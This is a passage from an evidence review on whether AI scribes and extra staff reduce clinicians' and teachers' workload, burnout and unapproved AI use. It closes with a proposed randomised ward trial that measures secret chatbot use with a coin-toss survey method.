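Studies without a comparison group report larger improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians at six American health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Some of that fall may come from the novelty of the tool, or from burnt-out clinicians having a better month after a bad one. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) randomised 160 volunteers, but only to the order in which they tried two scribes, so there was no group without a scribe.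 Burnout was lower with both scribes than before the trial.

The pooled evidence is much less certain than any single study suggests. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* estimates that AI scribes reduce documentation time by 0.24 standard deviations, a small effect. The interval around that estimate runs from a large reduction (1.10) to a sizeable increase (0.61).

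Clinicians' impressions aren't enough to establish whether AI scribes save time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time. Computer records showed that these physicians were no more likely to have saved time than the others. The records did show a modest saving of about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every ten-percentage-point increase in use. At that rate, a physician who used the scribe in half her visits would save about 20 minutes over an eight-hour clinic.

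That result is a reason to give less weight to the earlier surveys in which around 70% of British GPs who used AI said it reduced their work. The GPs may be right on average, but an individual doctor's answer is a poor guide to whether she has more time.

### What fills the time

The best evidence on how clinicians use the time that AI scribes save comes from a non-randomised study at five American hospitals, which followed more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians for over two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a fall of about 10%. They saw half a patient more per week, and their use of the record system outside working hours did not differ significantly from that of the other clinicians.

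Saving 16 minutes a day adds up to 80 minutes over a five-day week. If a visit takes half an hour including the note, the extra half-visit a week would use 15 minutes, less than a fifth of the time saved. The New Zealand health minister's claim of one more patient per shift would be about ten times that increase for somebody working five shifts a week, although emergency departments work very differently from clinics. The researchers don't know where the remaining time went. Total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes a day, slightly less than the fall in documentation time, so clinicians may have spent a little of the time saved on other computer work.

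Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said that time savings this modest probably can't explain all of the fall in burnout found in other studies. Only 32% of clinicians with a scribe used it in more than half of their visits. They saved three times as much documentation time, but they may have been the ones whose work best suited a scribe.

An AI scribe can even increase after-hours work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* also describes a comparison of 99 clinicians using DAX with similar colleagues. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but time in the record system after hours rose significantly. One possible reason is that clinicians saved the drafts to review later. If so, they were checking them in the evening, while also remembering details of fifteen or twenty other patients.

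Outside medicine and teaching, the savings are also small. Bowie reports that only about 26% of British civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week, and that savings are lowest in departments with the most frontline staff. A job centre work coach, for example, can't get through back-to-back appointments any faster. Tools built for one task seem to do better. Between October 2025 and February 2026, probation officers used Justice Transcribe, a government transcription tool, to summarise more than 150,000 meetings, saving over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes per meeting. Probation reports are as sensitive as those in the Victorian child protection case.

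When saved time is filled with other work, whether pressure falls depends on who decides how to fill it. A teacher who chooses to spend a saved hour on better feedback is under less pressure, even though her hours haven't changed, because she could have gone home instead. A teacher whose head teacher fills the hour with another class is under as much pressure as before. In the earlier model of the nurse's choice, an hour has become less valuable to the first teacher but not to the second. Both would be among the 55% in the Bett survey whose hours stayed the same.

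Trials that count minutes also don't show how carefully physicians check the AI's drafts. The time a physician spends on a note includes reading the draft, so she can save more time by reading it less carefully. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and one participant reported a mild adverse event. The average time saving of 9.5% doesn't distinguish faster writing from less careful reading. If people used the extra minutes to check the drafts, as supporters of reducing workload hope, the measured saving would shrink.

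### Adding people

Extra staff may relieve more pressure than software, but the evidence for them is much thinner. Long before AI scribes, some emergency departments employed human ones, who sat with the doctor and typed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of such a programme at two American teaching hospitals, where the time spent documenting fell by 36%. That is more than three times the relative reduction at the five hospitals with AI scribes. Departments that hire scribes may have had the worst paperwork already, so we can't tell from the two percentages how much better a person is.

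Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tried a system in which AI drafted each clinical note and a remote human scribe reviewed it, finished it and entered it in the patient's record. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of 181 clinicians in adult primary care that measured work done between 5:30 pm and 7 am, at weekends and on holidays. That work fell by nearly 42%, according to Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians*, and the share of notes left open for two business days or more fell by 66%.

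This is the largest fall in after-hours work in any of the scribe studies, probably because someone else checked the drafts. With AI alone, the clinician has to review the draft herself, which is the step she is most tempted to skip when she is tired. The study used existing records instead of assigning clinicians at random, so those who got the service may have differed from those who didn't. A remote scribe also can't catch every mistake. If a patient has stopped taking a drug and nobody mentions it in the appointment, the scribe can't know, and the doctor may read a finished note less carefully than a rough one.

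Neither study of human help measured whether staff broke fewer rules or made fewer errors. The closest evidence is still the Dutch study by Van der Veen and colleagues, which linked heavier caseloads to more barcode workarounds. They compared busy shifts with quieter ones, but did not test the effect of adding a nurse to a busy ward.

National trends can't fill this gap. The British government's 2025 survey of more than 10,800 teachers and school leaders recorded shorter weekly hours than in any year since 2022, along with better wellbeing, according to Schools Week (Chantler-Hicks, 2025). Daniel Kebede, general secretary of the National Education Union, still called workload "the real crisis". Teachers' use of AI grew quickly over the same years despite the shorter hours, but this isn't a fair test of whether reducing workload reduces AI use, because the tools were also improving and AI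 might itself have helped shorten the hours.

### From a lighter load to fewer unapproved tools

The studies described here report time, hours, quality and burnout, but not whether people used unapproved AI less after their workload fell. The case for reducing workload to curb unapproved AI use therefore rests on inference, and each step in the reasoning needs its own evidence.

Measures to reduce workload help only if they make people less busy. AI tools may not, since they often save 15 to 20 minutes a day and other work can fill that time. Extra staff and smaller caseloads should work better, provided the employer doesn't respond by admitting more patients.

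For a lighter workload to reduce the use of unapproved AI tools, it also has to make people more willing to follow rules. The evidence from the Dutch nurses supports this, but scanning a copied wristband is a shortcut that exists only because proper scanning is slow. People also use chatbots for reasons other than saving time. Some of the Swedish physicians wanted a second opinion on a rare disease, which they would want on a quiet day too.

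The weakest assumption is that people who already use an unapproved tool will give it up when the pressure eases. In the worked example, the nurse started checking again when extra staff were added, but she kept using the chatbot, even though the example left out the effect of habit. Reducing the workload might do more to prevent other people from starting than to get current users to stop.

The inference that a lighter workload leads to better checking of AI output is more direct and has some experimental support. The developers in Padmakumar's study were less likely to use AI output unchanged when they had more time, but the pathologists switched from right answers to wrong ones just as often without a countdown as with one.

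### A trial that would test it

Part of the method already exists in a trial that will run in English colleges from February to May 2027, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. Researchers will randomly assign subject departments to receive guidance on Copilot or carry on as usual. Teachers will record their AI use and planning time in a weekly diary that takes less than five minutes. Adding a question about whether they used a college or personal account would start to measure unapproved use. However, the trial tests guidance and does not reduce the work teachers are assigned.

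A trial of reducing workload could use hospital wards that all have the same approved tool and the same written rule on AI. Hospitals rarely fill every vacancy at once, so researchers could randomly choose which wards get their extra nurse first, as in the Wisconsin trial. The hospital would be hiring the nurses anyway, so the added cost would mainly be that of the research. Researchers would record patients per nurse and overtime throughout to check that the workload fell, since managers might send more patients to the newly staffed wards.

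Unapproved use is the hard thing to measure, because a nurse has good reason to lie about it. One old survey technique helps. Each nurse privately tosses a coin before answering whether she used a personal AI account for work that week. If it lands heads she says yes whatever the truth, and if it lands tails she answers honestly. No single yes incriminates anybody, but the researchers can still work out the share of real users:

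**share of users = 2 × (share answering yes) − 1**

If a coin flip tells about half of respondents to say yes regardless and the rest to answer truthfully, a 60% yes rate means about 20% used a personal account. The coin makes the answers noisier, so the trial needs more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group, compared with about 290 if everyone answered a direct question truthfully. Nurses on the same ward copy each other, which raises the number further. A trial this large would be feasible across a few large hospitals but not in one small one.

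Researchers would need to measure checking separately, since extra staff could make people more careful with AI without reducing the number who use it. They could compare a sample of the approved tool's drafts with the final notes and recordings of the consultations, and count the draft errors that remained in the notes.

The trial should last at least a year, since a habit formed in one winter might take another winter to fade. It should also report results separately for nurses who joined after the extra staff arrived, because they would never have needed the chatbot to get through a bad shift on that ward. If they used it as often as their colleagues did, pressure probably didn't start the habit.
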